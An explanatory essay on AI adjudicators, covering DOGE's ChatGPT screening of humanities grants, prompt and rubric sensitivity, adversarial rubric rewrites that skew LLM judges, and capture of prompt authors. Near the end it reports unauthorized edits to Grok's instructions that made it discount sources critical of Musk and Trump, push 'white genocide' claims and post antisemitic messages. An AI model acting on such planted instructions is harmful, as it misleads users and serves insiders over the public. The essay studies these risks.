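The plaintiffs' figures allow a rough estimate of the split. The plaintiffs say that staff and ChatGPT both left about 400 grants from Joe Biden's presidency unflagged. If those 400 were all among the 1,162 that staff had considered no concern, ChatGPT answered "Yes" for about 760 of the 1,162, or nearly two-thirds. The remaining 300 or so of the 1,057 would then be grants that staff had flagged.

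A "No" from ChatGPT gave a grant little protection. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, DOGE presumed that the 400 unflagged grants were wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. Only about 40 Biden-era grants survived, including editions of the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not stay on the list of grants to keep. If DOGE followed that rule, every surviving grant was one that ChatGPT had labeled "No", and about one in ten of those survived. The prompt determined the label and the recorded reason for hundreds of cancellations, but a narrower prompt would probably not have saved most of the grants.

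### "At all"

The words "at all" set the lowest possible threshold. Trump's order had asked agencies to list grantees who received money "to provide or advance" DEI programmes, services or activities, and the NEH's staff had been looking for grants that promoted DEI. A project can relate to DEI without promoting it. ChatGPT answered "Yes" to a grant for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an episode of mass violence against Black people during Reconstruction, after the American Civil War. It explained that the event had "significantly impacted Black civil rights". It also answered "Yes" to a grant for a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs.

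Taken literally, the question covers opposition to DEI as well as support for it. A book attacking DEI relates to DEI, so an accurate answer for that book would also have been "Yes."

Staff had found no concern in any of the 1,162 grants, while ChatGPT answered "Yes" for perhaps 760. The wording may not explain all of the difference, because the judges differed as well as the questions. The staff worked with humanities projects for a living, while ChatGPT had only a short description of each one. To isolate the effect of the wording, someone would have to give ChatGPT the same descriptions and ask whether each project promoted DEI.

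### An undefined term

Some of ChatGPT's explanations fit no familiar meaning of DEI. McMahon's examples include these:

| What the grant was for | ChatGPT's explanation for "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
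| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| A philosophy and literature discussion programme in Texas | It helps people exchange ideas and "develop critical thinking" |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | It shows the industry's influence on municipal officials |

Fox did not put his own definition of DEI in the prompt. He testified that a grant counted as DEI if it focused on a minority group, which he understood in terms of ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. Roman law and the Boston Pops do not meet that definition. Because the prompt didn't define the term, ChatGPT's training determined what it meant, and the result was broader than Fox's own view.

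The applicants' adjectives may also have mattered. A whaling museum had described its planned exhibition as "inclusive", and ChatGPT's explanation was that an inclusive experience "is aligned with DEI principles". Applicants had good reason to write this way, because the law that created the NEH requires its chair to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented.

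A definition would have made the labels more coherent, but not necessarily fairer. If Fox had put his own definition into the prompt, the whaling museum and the Dutch house might not have been labelled. The Colfax documentary still would have been, as would a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. Fox defended both labels under oath, saying the first project was "focused on a singular race" and the second was about Jewish culture and the voices of women in it. A precise prompt would have produced labels that matched his standard more closely, and McMahon found that standard unconstitutional.

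### "Yes" or "No"

NEH staff had used four ratings, so a reader could distinguish a project with a slight connection to DEI from one devoted to it. Fox's prompt required one of two answers, so ChatGPT could not indicate that difference or flag a description as too short to judge. Fox also removed the difference from the staff's ratings when he converted low, medium and high all to "Yes".

When ChatGPT must answer yes or no, its answer in close cases depends heavily on where the cutoff is. McMahon compares two projects involving veterans. One was a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT answered "Yes" because the project would recognise their contributions. The other offered war-themed literature to veterans and serving soldiers and, in separate forums, to the West Texas community. ChatGPT answered "No" because the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon concludes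 that the difference was race.

She is probably right, since the first explanation refers to Chinese American veterans and links recognising them to DEI. But the projects also differed in purpose and activities, so the comparison is not a clean swap test. A swap test would keep one description, change only "Chinese American" to "West Texan", and ask again.

The format also put the verdict before the reasons. A language model writes from beginning to end, so unless it works through the question before answering, it settles on "Yes" or "No" before writing the explanation. The explanation can then make the verdict sound reasonable but can't change it. The limit of 120 characters, or about 20 words, also left little room for a qualification.

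McMahon suspects that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them. If the estimate of 400 negative answers is about right, ChatGPT did not do so every time. It may still have leaned towards "Yes", and someone could test for this by asking whether each project was unrelated to DEI. If ChatGPT answered "Yes" to both questions about the same grant, that would show that the form of the question mattered more than the grant.

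### Who wrote the verdicts?

The government argued in court that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, and that Fox had used the chatbot only to highlight relevant context in the descriptions and inform the rationales. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". The government also denied classifying grants by race or other protected characteristics, and said it had legitimate reasons for the cancellations, such as following an elected administration's priorities and reducing waste.

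The first argument is partly right. The prompt did not mention race, religion or sex, and ChatGPT had learned to connect those subjects with DEI in training. Fox could not have known from the prompt that a Dutch colonial house would end up on the list.

McMahon rejected the argument in her ruling of 7 May 2026. She wrote that DOGE had "selected the AI tool, formulated the prompt, and defined the operative viewpoint-based criterion". Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that he had left alone after reading ChatGPT's explanation and disagreeing with it. She compared the government's excuse to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented citations and blames the chatbot, and held that an AI system's classifications become the government's own when the government adopts them in its official actions.

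McMahon's reasoning gives two grounds for responsibility: writing the question and adopting the answers. Fox did both, which made this an easy case. If an agency instead bought a finished product whose supplier had written the prompt, her point about adoption suggests that the agency would still have to answer for the results. OpenAI was not a defendant, and the ruling does not settle what the supplier or the developer would owe to the people affected.

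Even a carefully worded and accurate prompt would not have made DOGE's decisions lawful, because McMahon found that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. She also found that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, says the order protects all of the more than 1,400 grantees.

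A higher court may still disagree with McMahon. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, says on its page *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* that the federal appeals court in New York is considering whether the cancellations violated the right to equal protection. The constitutional rules McMahon applied bind the government, so her decision does not directly govern a private employer or a betting exchange that judges people with a badly worded prompt.

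### What a written prompt reveals

Fox's method had one advantage over his earlier lists: a judge could read his question to ChatGPT, compare it with the answers and see what standard he had applied. Nobody can inspect the private judgment that made a grant one of the "Craziest". If he used the same prompt throughout, he also could not soften the question for a favoured museum. Advocates of fixed prompts promise both benefits.

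However, the grantees did not get them in time. The termination notices did not mention ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed any use of AI, and claimed that this record was complete. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* notes that the court fully granted the plaintiffs' demand for more evidence in December 2025, and that McMahon had to order compliance again in February. About 3,700 more documents eventually revealed how DOGE had chosen the grants. In Hall's scheme for prediction markets, by contrast, traders could read the prompt before they bet.

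The prompt may not have been the same for all 1,162 grants. The plaintiffs quote a final instruction, which McMahon leaves out, telling ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Yet the explanation for the plastics project begins with "This description", and the one for the West Texas project begins with "This initiative". ChatGPT may have failed to follow the instruction, or some of the answers may have come from an earlier version of the prompt.

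### Why rerunning a prompt hides its influence

Nobody tested whether ChatGPT would have given the same answers if Fox had run his prompt again, so the case is evidence of how much influence a prompt's author has, but not of reproducibility. Even if a second run had returned identical answers, the Boston Pops recordings would still have carried the label.

The problem is general. Let $v(x,w)$ be the verdict on case $x$ when the prompt has wording $w$, and let $w_0$ be the wording that the author chose. Suppose for simplicity that the model always gives the same answer to the same words. Let $W$ be a set of wordings that reasonable people would accept as asking the same question. The sensitivity of the verdict is the share of those wordings that would reverse it:

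$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbf{1}\{v(x,w) \neq v(x,w_0)\}.$$

Every rerun uses $w_0$, so it returns $v(x,w_0)$ and gives no information about the other terms in the sum. Suppose 1,100 of 2,000 acceptable wordings lead to "Yes" and 900 lead to "No". If the author happens to choose one of the 1,100, the model will answer "Yes" on every run. The record will be unanimous, even though the party that wanted "No" would have won with 45 per cent of the acceptable wordings.

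The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested 2,000 rewordings of each of several legal questions and found that language models' judgments were highly sensitive to phrasing. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested prompts that tell a model to act as a judge and also found that small changes in presentation could alter the verdict.

Many tests of AI judges do not measure the effect of prompt wording. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeated their legal questions in identical words, so the changes they recorded in the answers came from the computation alone. Norman and colleagues varied the order of the answers but not the template, and a model's judgments can be unaffected by order but still change with the phrasing.

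As models become better at following instructions, their answers should vary less between prompts that mean the same thing. Their answers should still often differ between "Does this project relate at all to DEI?" and "Does this project promote DEI?", because those questions mean different things. The prompt author's choice between the two will matter just as much, and better models will apply the chosen question more faithfully.

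Sensitivity to paraphrase is also useful to an author who wants a particular result. Suppose only 10 per cent of the acceptable wordings lead to "No". An author who privately tries 20 of them, chosen at random, has a good chance of finding at least one that does:

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

The author can then publish that wording and discard the rest. A cryptographic commitment would prove that nobody changed the prompt afterwards, but it would not show how many versions the author had tried beforehand.

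Fixing the prompt before the evidence exists makes it harder to search for a wording that gives a preferred result. A market maker who writes the terms of a suit contract in May cannot test them on photographs taken in June, although testing them on old photographs of similar jackets might work nearly as well. Fox had all the descriptions in front of him when he wrote his question. There is no sign that he searched for a wording that would produce more cancellations, and he had little need to, because the words "at all" in his question already favored cancellation.

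The same spreadsheet could have included a second column answering whether each project promoted DEI. Where the two answers differed, the label would have depended on which question was used, and someone could have read the application before cancelling the grant.

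## How does a rubric settle cases before they are heard?

Fox's prompt to ChatGPT contained one question. A rubric usually contains several criteria and instructions for combining them, so its author makes many more choices, any of which can change who wins.

Suppose a city uses an AI adjudicator to choose between two bids to build a school. The model scores each bid out of 10 on price, quality and delivery, and the rubric sets the percentage weight of each criterion. Bid A is cheaper, but bid B offers better work.

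| | Price | Quality | Delivery | Total at 50/30/20 | Total at 30/50/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid A | 9 | 5 | 6 | **7.2** | 6.4 |
| Bid B | 6 | 9 | 5 | 6.7 | **7.3** |

A wins if price counts for 50 per cent and quality for 30, and B wins if the author reverses those weights. A city short of money could defend the first rubric, and one that has just paid to repair a badly built school could defend the second. Both rubrics are perfectly repeatable and pass a swap test.

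If $p$, $q$ and $d$ are the weights on price, quality and delivery, A's lead over B is

$$(9-6)p + (5-9)q + (6-5)d = 3p - 4q + d.$$

With delivery fixed at 20 per cent, A wins only if price counts for more than three-sevenths of the total (about 42.9 per cent). Weighting price and quality equally, at 40 per cent each, gives the contract to B by 7.0 to 6.8. A wins under about 54 per cent of all possible weightings. A rubric's author therefore chooses the winner by setting the weights, even if they have no favourite and don't notice they are doing it. An author who knows that one likely bidder is cheaper and the other is better can do this deliberately, before either bid arrives and without naming anyone.

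### The parts of a rubric

The weights are easy to inspect, but the scoring scale can matter as much. Suppose the price score starts at 10 for a bid of $10 million and falls by one point per extra million. Bid A, at $11 million, gets 9, and bid B, at $14 million, gets 6. If the rubric's author takes off half a point per million instead, the scores become 9.5 and 8. B then wins by 7.7 to 7.45, although A won under the same 50/30/20 weights with the original scale.

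A threshold can make the weights irrelevant. Requiring at least 6 for quality disqualifies builder A, and requiring at least 6 for delivery disqualifies builder B. If a cautious author sets both minimums, the city has no builder to choose.

Other parts of a rubric can also favour one kind of bidder, even when there is a good reason for the choice:

| Part | A reasonable choice | Who tends to gain |
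|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Count past work for the city, as a sign of reliability | The current supplier, over newcomers |
| Examples | Show the model a successful bid for a large project | Firms whose bids resemble the example |
| Tie-break | Choose the cheaper bid, to save public money | Low-cost firms |
| Admissible sources | Accept only audited accounts and published reviews, which are hard to fake | Established companies |

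The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose an AI adjudicator decides insurance claims, and the evidence makes a claim valid with probability $r$. Let $c_1$ be the harm of paying an invalid claim and $c_2$ the harm of refusing a valid one. Paying does less expected harm when

$$(1-r)\,c_1 < r\,c_2, \quad \text{or} \quad r > \frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}.$$

If paying an invalid claim is as bad as refusing a valid one, the model should pay whenever a claim is more likely valid than not. An author who thinks a wrong payment is three times as bad as a wrong refusal will set the bar at 75 per cent. Suppose there are 100 claims, each 60 per cent likely to be valid. The insurer would pay all of them under the 50 per cent bar, including about 40 it doesn't owe, and none under the 75 per cent bar, leaving about 60 people with valid claims unpaid. Reading the same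 evidence more accurately would not settle which bar is right, because that depends on whose losses the author thinks matter more.

### Writing a rubric in practice

Authors seldom publish how they arrived at a rubric, but *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, a study published by the newsletter Free Systems in July 2026, describes the process. The researchers collected 10,000 sets of contract rules from Kalshi and Polymarket and tried to predict from the wording alone which contracts traders would dispute. After reading some of the rules and discussing them with Anthropic's Claude, they listed ten common faults, such as failing to name the source that decides the outcome. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then graded contracts on each fault, from 0 for no concern to 3 for severe ambiguity.

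The first version of the instructions listed institutions such as the Federal Reserve, FIFA and Billboard as examples to clarify a criterion. GPT-4.1 in effect limited the criterion to the names on the list and failed to recognise comparable bodies in other fields, so the researchers replaced the names with a general description.

They also thought GPT-4.1 was too lenient with contracts that relied on "a consensus of credible reporting", the phrase in the suit contract, so they instructed it to grade the weakest way of settling that a contract allowed. If a contract named an official source but fell back on press reports, the press reports now determined the grade. That is sensible for finding loopholes, but someone who expected most contracts never to reach the fallback could just as sensibly have graded the most likely route. The model and the contracts stayed the same, but the grades moved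 towards what the researchers considered correct.

The researchers then trained several statistical models to predict disputes from the ten grades. The best of them gave the disputed contract a higher risk score than an undisputed one in about three pairs out of four:

$$P(\text{score}_{\text{disputed}} > \text{score}_{\text{undisputed}}) \approx 0.75.$$

Random guessing would score 0.5. The researchers sorted the contracts into bond-style grades, and people had disputed contracts graded CCC, the worst grade, 3.4 times as often as those graded A, the best. The strongest warning signs of a dispute were a vaguely defined question, uncertainty over which person or organisation counted, and a missing source.

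This is a good result for a method that uses only the text, though it may partly reflect famous disputes in GPT-4.1's training data. The researchers plan to test the method on contracts that have not yet settled. They also note that an event that is hard to judge may be hard to write rules for, and clearer wording would not prevent the dispute in that case.

In the study, the statistical model learned from traders' actual disputes how much each fault should count. Many rubrics lack such an outside check. A city that chooses bid A, for example, never finds out how bid B's school would have turned out, so it has no comparable data from which to learn the right weights for price and quality.

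### Edits that pass inspection

A rubric can pass a check against known answers and still go wrong on other cases. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) had a model use a written rubric to choose the better of two chatbot answers. They then used an automated search to find natural-looking rewrites of the rubric that preserved the model's agreement with human raters on one set of comparisons but lowered it on another.

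In the worst case, a test of how harmless answers were, agreement rose from 68.6 to 70.6 per cent on the set used for checking but fell from 82.6 to 54.7 per cent on the other set, where guessing would have given about 50. In a test of helpfulness, the largest fall was 9.5 percentage points. The rewritten rubrics also caused large falls when two other models used them.

Careful reading might not have caught the problem, since people and two AI models tended to prefer the rewritten rubrics to the originals in blind comparisons. One rewrite favored short answers, which sounds reasonable, but the judge then began to prefer answers that left out useful information. Requiring the rubric to pass a second check on different data helped in some settings, but in the worst case the full 27.9-point drop remained.

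The researchers were looking for harmful edits, so these figures indicate what a determined author could do, not what usually happens. But they also tried rewrites produced without any feedback on the results, and these lowered agreement on the second set in nine of twelve comparisons, by one to five points. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, but an honest author who only tidies a rubric could plausibly shift the verdicts too. If a supplier shows the city that its judge agrees with experts about road contracts, the city should want the same test on school contracts.

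### How much of the verdict comes from the rubric?

All of this assumes that the model follows its rubric. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested that assumption on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four AI judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. If judge and rubric agree, the five scores should largely determine the verdict. The researchers therefore fitted the equation

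$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict in comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight that the judge appears to give that criterion. The remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, is the part of the verdict that the scores do not explain. They also tried a more flexible equation, in which criteria could interact, and kept whichever fitted better.

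| Judge | Variation in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with step-by-step reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without it | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with step-by-step reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without it | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures probably overstate how far the judges strayed from the rubric. Under the rubric, they had to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. A judge that gave more weight to correctness in a mathematics question and to style in a poem would be following the rubric, but an equation with fixed weights would leave some of that variation unexplained. Still, this is unlikely to account for 90 per cent. The models are also old for late 2026, and better ones may follow a rubric much more closely.

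Feuer and colleagues also found that, for most pairs of criteria, the rankings of the models under evaluation had a correlation above 0.93, so a model that did well on style almost always did well on correctness too. Some of this correlation may be real, since a strong model tends to be good at several things. But the judges may also have formed one general impression of each answer and based all five scores on it. If a judge treated the school bids that way and gave A an 8 on everything and B a 7, A would win under any weights, and the judge's training would have decided the contract, rather than the 50/30/20 split the city had argued over for so long.

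A city can easily fix part of this by asking the model only for the scores and using ordinary software to apply the weights. The total will then follow the rubric exactly, but the scores may still reflect a single impression. Asking for one score at a time may not solve that problem. When the researchers tried it, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

### Rules and standards

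Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive safely. The legal economist Louis Kaplow described the difference as largely one of timing, because lawmakers decide what a rule requires in advance, while a court decides what a standard requires after the event. With an AI adjudicator, the timing also affects who has the discretion. Whoever writes a precise rubric exercises that discretion while writing it. If the rubric is vague, the model's training fills the gap, as it did when Fox left DEI undefined.

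The city could drop its weights and tell the model to choose "the bid that offers the best value". The model would still have to trade price against quality, and A would still win only if price counted for enough. But nobody could read the weights, which the city could have stated in a sentence. A bidder with access to the model could estimate them, with a lot of work, by submitting hundreds of invented bids and fitting an equation like Feuer's.

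Five law professors had an AI model regrade exams in four subjects, sometimes with little guidance and sometimes with detailed instructions. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, the model's grades correlated highly with the professors' own, at times almost as closely as when professors regrade their own exams. Eric Posner, one of the five, says a more structured rubric brings the model closer to one particular professor's approach. It also leaves less room to reward a good answer that the professor did not expect. Posner doubts that an exam has one objectively correct grade, so a model that matches a professor has reproduced one of several reasonable standards.

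*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) examines what happens when instructions contain a word with several legitimate meanings and the model settles on one. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that a new law prohibited because they depict "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes-or-no answer hides that. When people interpret a law, someone usually has to give reasons that others can challenge, but nobody had to give reasons for ChatGPT's interpretation, and there was no way to challenge it.

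Different models can also fill the same gap differently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which several models applied principles from Anthropic's constitution and disagreed about what benefits humanity in 85 per cent of the scenarios. The builder chosen under the words "best value" might therefore depend on which model the city bought.

Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, makes a similar point about contract law. Lawyers have long argued over whether a contract is a promise that people have a duty to keep or a choice between performing and paying damages. Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, concludes that choosing a language model is now "an exercise of legal judgment". A prompt author can therefore seek a preferred result by choosing the model as well as the wording.

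### A stricter judge than the judges

Posner and Shivam Saran have compared AI models with human judges under both kinds of law. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy had influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment. No prompt the researchers tried made GPT-4o behave more like the judges. Lawyers call GPT-4o's approach formalism, which means following the law as written whatever the consequences.

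A war crimes appeal is an unusual case, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the comparison with a car accident. A passenger has suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and the driver and passenger both live in the other state. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so the court has to decide which state's law applies.

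In Wyoming, a rule requires the court to use the law of the place where the accident happened. In South Dakota, a standard requires it to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment treats as the state where both parties live. Sixty-one federal judges had each decided one of eight versions of the case, which varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times.

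| | Federal judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the law, as the experiment defined it | 52% | 100% |
| Should have applied the cap | 46% | 50% |
| Applied the cap | 31% | 50% |

Sympathy for a party made no clear difference to either. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, perhaps because it denied a badly injured person full compensation. They applied it less often than the law required, by 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard. This fits the usual view that standards give judges more freedom. But the two states' laws also point to different places, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of vagueness from the judges' views about which place should matter.

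GPT-5's perfect score comes from 200 runs on eight versions of a single dispute, so it gives little idea of how the model would do on other legal questions. For the runs under the South Dakota standard, the experimenters decided in advance which answer was correct, and Posner and Saran are not certain that the law requires that answer. A judge who weighed other connections to the case and chose the other state may have been using discretion that the standard allows. GPT-5 chose the state where both people lived in all 100 of its South Dakota runs, in effect treating the standard as a rule.

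The human judges made the right choice of law about half the time, and a difference of $500,000 depended on that choice. For people who have planned around the law, this is a serious argument in favour of AI judges.

Posner and Saran nevertheless concluded from their first study that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their view that human judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength", because those judges can depart from rules that would produce bad results. Posner and Saran also reasoned that GPT-4o decided much as students do, and that few people think students are better judges than professionals. But that comparison doesn't establish which group was right in this case. Experience may have taught the professionals when to depart from a rule, or made them more willing to put their own preferences ahead of the law.

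Posner has also suggested why the models are so strict. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that they learn from the "official story" of law. Judges write opinions as if the rules had produced the result, whatever their actual reasons, and a model trained on those opinions learns to decide the way judges say they do.

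The same strictness gives more power to whoever writes a rubric. The human judges applied the damages cap only about two-thirds as often as the law required. A model that behaves like GPT-5 would apply every clause in full, including the city's two minimum scores that exclude both builders. A human official would probably have waived one of those minimums. The rubric's writer can add a clause that allows exceptions when a rule would cause injustice, but "injustice" is a standard, and its meaning would depend on the model. Some other models that Posner and Saran tested, including GPT-4o, avoided the cap much as the judges did, so an injured passenger with a claim under Kansas law would have had a better chance of escaping the cap with GPT-4o than with GPT-5.

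## Who controls the verdicts once the author of the instructions replaces the voters?

In the car accident case that Posner and Saran studied, the damages cap could save the driver $500,000, and GPT-5 applied it more strictly than GPT-4o did. If a court used such a model, whoever chose it would influence the award without hearing the case, and the driver and the passenger would probably have no say in the choice.

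A few large holders dominate UMA's votes, and replacing them with a model would end their power over individual disputes. Someone would still have to choose the model, write its instructions and decide which evidence it may use. Hall accepts this in his essay for a16z crypto and describes the goal as moving people from "ad hoc case-by-case judgment to systematic rule-setting". A rule applies to every case the model judges, so controlling the rule is usually worth more than controlling a single vote.

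### Where someone can intervene

At least seven people or groups can influence an AI adjudicator's verdict, and most of them act before the case exists.

| Who | What control costs | Who would notice | Cases affected by one act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | A great deal for an outsider, little for an employee who can edit the training data | Very few people, since nobody can read a lean in the weights | Every case that any institution gives to that model |
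| Whoever chooses the model | The authority to buy it, and some private testing | Losing parties, if they can test the alternatives | All of one institution's cases |
| The prompt author | The time it takes to write a sentence | Anyone who can read the prompt and try it out | Every case under that prompt |
| The rubric author | The same, or lobbying if the author is someone else | Rival bidders or claimants, if they can see the rubric | Every case under that rubric |
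| Whoever names the admissible sources | Little for the person who writes the list; an outsider has to plant or alter evidence | People who follow the same events through other sources | Every case that depends on those sources |
| Whoever may update any of these | Access to an account or a server | Users, if the answers change conspicuously | Every later case, until someone reverses the change |
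| Whoever hears appeals | Votes, bribes or threats in each dispute | The parties to that dispute | Usually one |

A buyer who wanted a particular result could run five models on last year's cases, count how often each one produced that result, and buy the one that did so most often. The buyer could then defend the choice as an ordinary purchase based on price or speed, and a losing party could expose the motive only by repeating the comparison.

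The list of admissible sources can decide a case by itself. Traders bet more than $6 million on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Hall asks whether the contract should have followed "official information" or a "consensus of credible reporting". A model instructed to use official information would have named Maduro on every run, even though the government supplying it was a party to the dispute.

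Anyone who can update the judge can undo what everyone else decided. Hall's scheme prevents such updates once trading in a contract opens. But an agency that uses the same judge for years needs some way to correct mistakes, and an employee with the access to remove a bias can also add one.

An appeals body affects fewer cases, but usually the ones with the most at stake. Controlling it most resembles controlling UMA's voters, because someone has to persuade, pay or frighten people in each dispute.

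### Buying votes and writing rules

Economists call it capture when someone with an interest in the outcome gains control of a deciding body or its rules. George Stigler gave the classic account in his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, arguing that industries often want regulation because rules can keep competitors out. A few firms each gain enough from a favourable rule to justify hiring lawyers and lobbyists. The losses are spread over millions of customers, most of whom lose too little to make learning about the rule worth the effort.

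One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and lower where trucks competed most directly with the railways. An honest inspector with an accurate scale would have enforced any of these limits impartially.

Some invented figures show how the same logic applies to AI judges. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 disputes a year with its policyholders, each over $10,000, and wins 600 of them. While token holders decide the disputes, the insurer can swing one by paying voters $4,000. Swinging 30 costs $120,000 and saves $300,000. But every payment involves people who might talk. If each has a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that all 30 stay secret is only

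$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21.$$

A model then replaces the voters, and the insurer persuades the person who writes the model's instructions to add a sentence that counts a missing receipt against the claimant. Suppose this sentence changes the verdict in 3 per cent of the 1,000 disputes, always in the insurer's favour. That is again 30 disputes and $300,000, but the insurer had to influence only one person, once. A policyholder who suspects manipulation can rerun the case under the new instructions, but every rerun will give the same verdict.

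The annual totals would not expose the insurer either. It now wins 630 disputes instead of 600, and a gap at least that large between two years would arise by chance about one time in six. Individual policyholders also have little reason to investigate. The sentence costs each of them $300 on average, so none would spend $5,000 on an inquiry, although an inquiry would be well worth the price if they all shared it.

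Buying votes still has some advantages. A buyer can pick the disputes with the most money in them, whereas the sentence in the instructions flips whichever close cases lack a receipt. Someone who has taken control of the instructions also stands to lose more if exposed, because a successful challenge to the sentence could reopen all 30 disputes at once. A trader with a fortune on a single contract would probably prefer to buy votes, unless the trader could write a prompt used only for that contract.

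People may also knowingly accept a rule that works against them. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained why in their 1978 article *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, an official proposes a budget, for example for a school, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls to a fixed fallback $q$. Suppose the voter whose choice decides the outcome wants to spend $m$, which is more than $q$, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. This voter accepts a proposal $x$ as long as it is no further from $m$ than the fallback is:

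$$|x-m| \leq |q-m|, \quad \text{so the highest acceptable budget is} \quad x = 2m-q.$$

If the voter wants $10 million and the fallback is $6 million, the official can get $14 million. With a fallback of $9 million, the official can get only $11 million. The vote is free and honest in both cases, but the official can get more when the fallback is worse for the voter.

Often, the parties can only accept or reject the instructions written for a judge, not amend them. How far the author can skew those instructions depends on how much the parties would lose by rejecting them.

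### A model without a stake and an author with one

Hall worries about "interested parties making ad hoc decisions", but an interested party that can write the rule does not need to make them. In his scheme, the creator of a contract writes the rule and may also trade.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a creator's prompt requires two independent sources before the model may answer "Yes". The creator privately runs the prompt on several hundred old contracts and learns that events with a 50 per cent chance lead to "Yes" only 46 per cent of the time. Other traders have read the prompt but not tested it, so they price "Yes" and "No" at 50 cents each. A "No" share is really worth 54 cents. If the creator buys 100,000 of them, the expected profit is

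$$100{,}000 \times (\$0.54 - \$0.50) = \$4{,}000.$$

The creator has not bribed anyone or changed the terms, and the model has no money on the outcome.

Gensyn's condition, that the verdict must not depend on the bets, does not rule this out. Traders who know the prompt will bet accordingly, so their bets $\theta$ help predict the verdict $\hat Y$ even for someone who knows the truth $Y$ and the state of the world $W$, unless the prompt $P$ also counts as given:

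$$\hat Y \perp \theta \mid (Y, W, P).$$

A model that is never shown the bets satisfies this version, whatever the prompt contains. But this version takes the prompt as given, so it does not account for the author's reasons for choosing that prompt, including any bets the author planned to make.

A creator who earns fees from trading has some reason to treat traders fairly, because they may leave if they catch the creator exploiting a prompt. That reason is weaker if the creator can trade anonymously. Outside the markets, the author's interest may be obvious, as it was when officials looking for grants to cancel asked ChatGPT about humanities grants.

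### Changes to Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI has described in unusual detail what can happen when someone edits a model's instructions. Its chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X, where users often ask it whether a claim is true.

In February 2025, users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added it without asking for approval, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out. The employee had changed which sources Grok could use, in favour of Musk, the company's owner, by adding a single line.

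At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the instructions again, and Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and that the person responsible had got around its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the answers around the clock.

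Publishing the prompts did not prevent another failure in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a code update that had been active for 16 hours, not the underlying model. The update had added instructions, including one not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

None of these changes required retraining the model. They affected a chatbot, not a judge, but a contract that Grok settled during those 16 hours would have paid out under the altered instructions. Hall's scheme offers protection here because the parties commit to a prompt in advance, so anyone can detect a later change to it. The commitment would not have helped if the harmful line had been in the prompt from the start.

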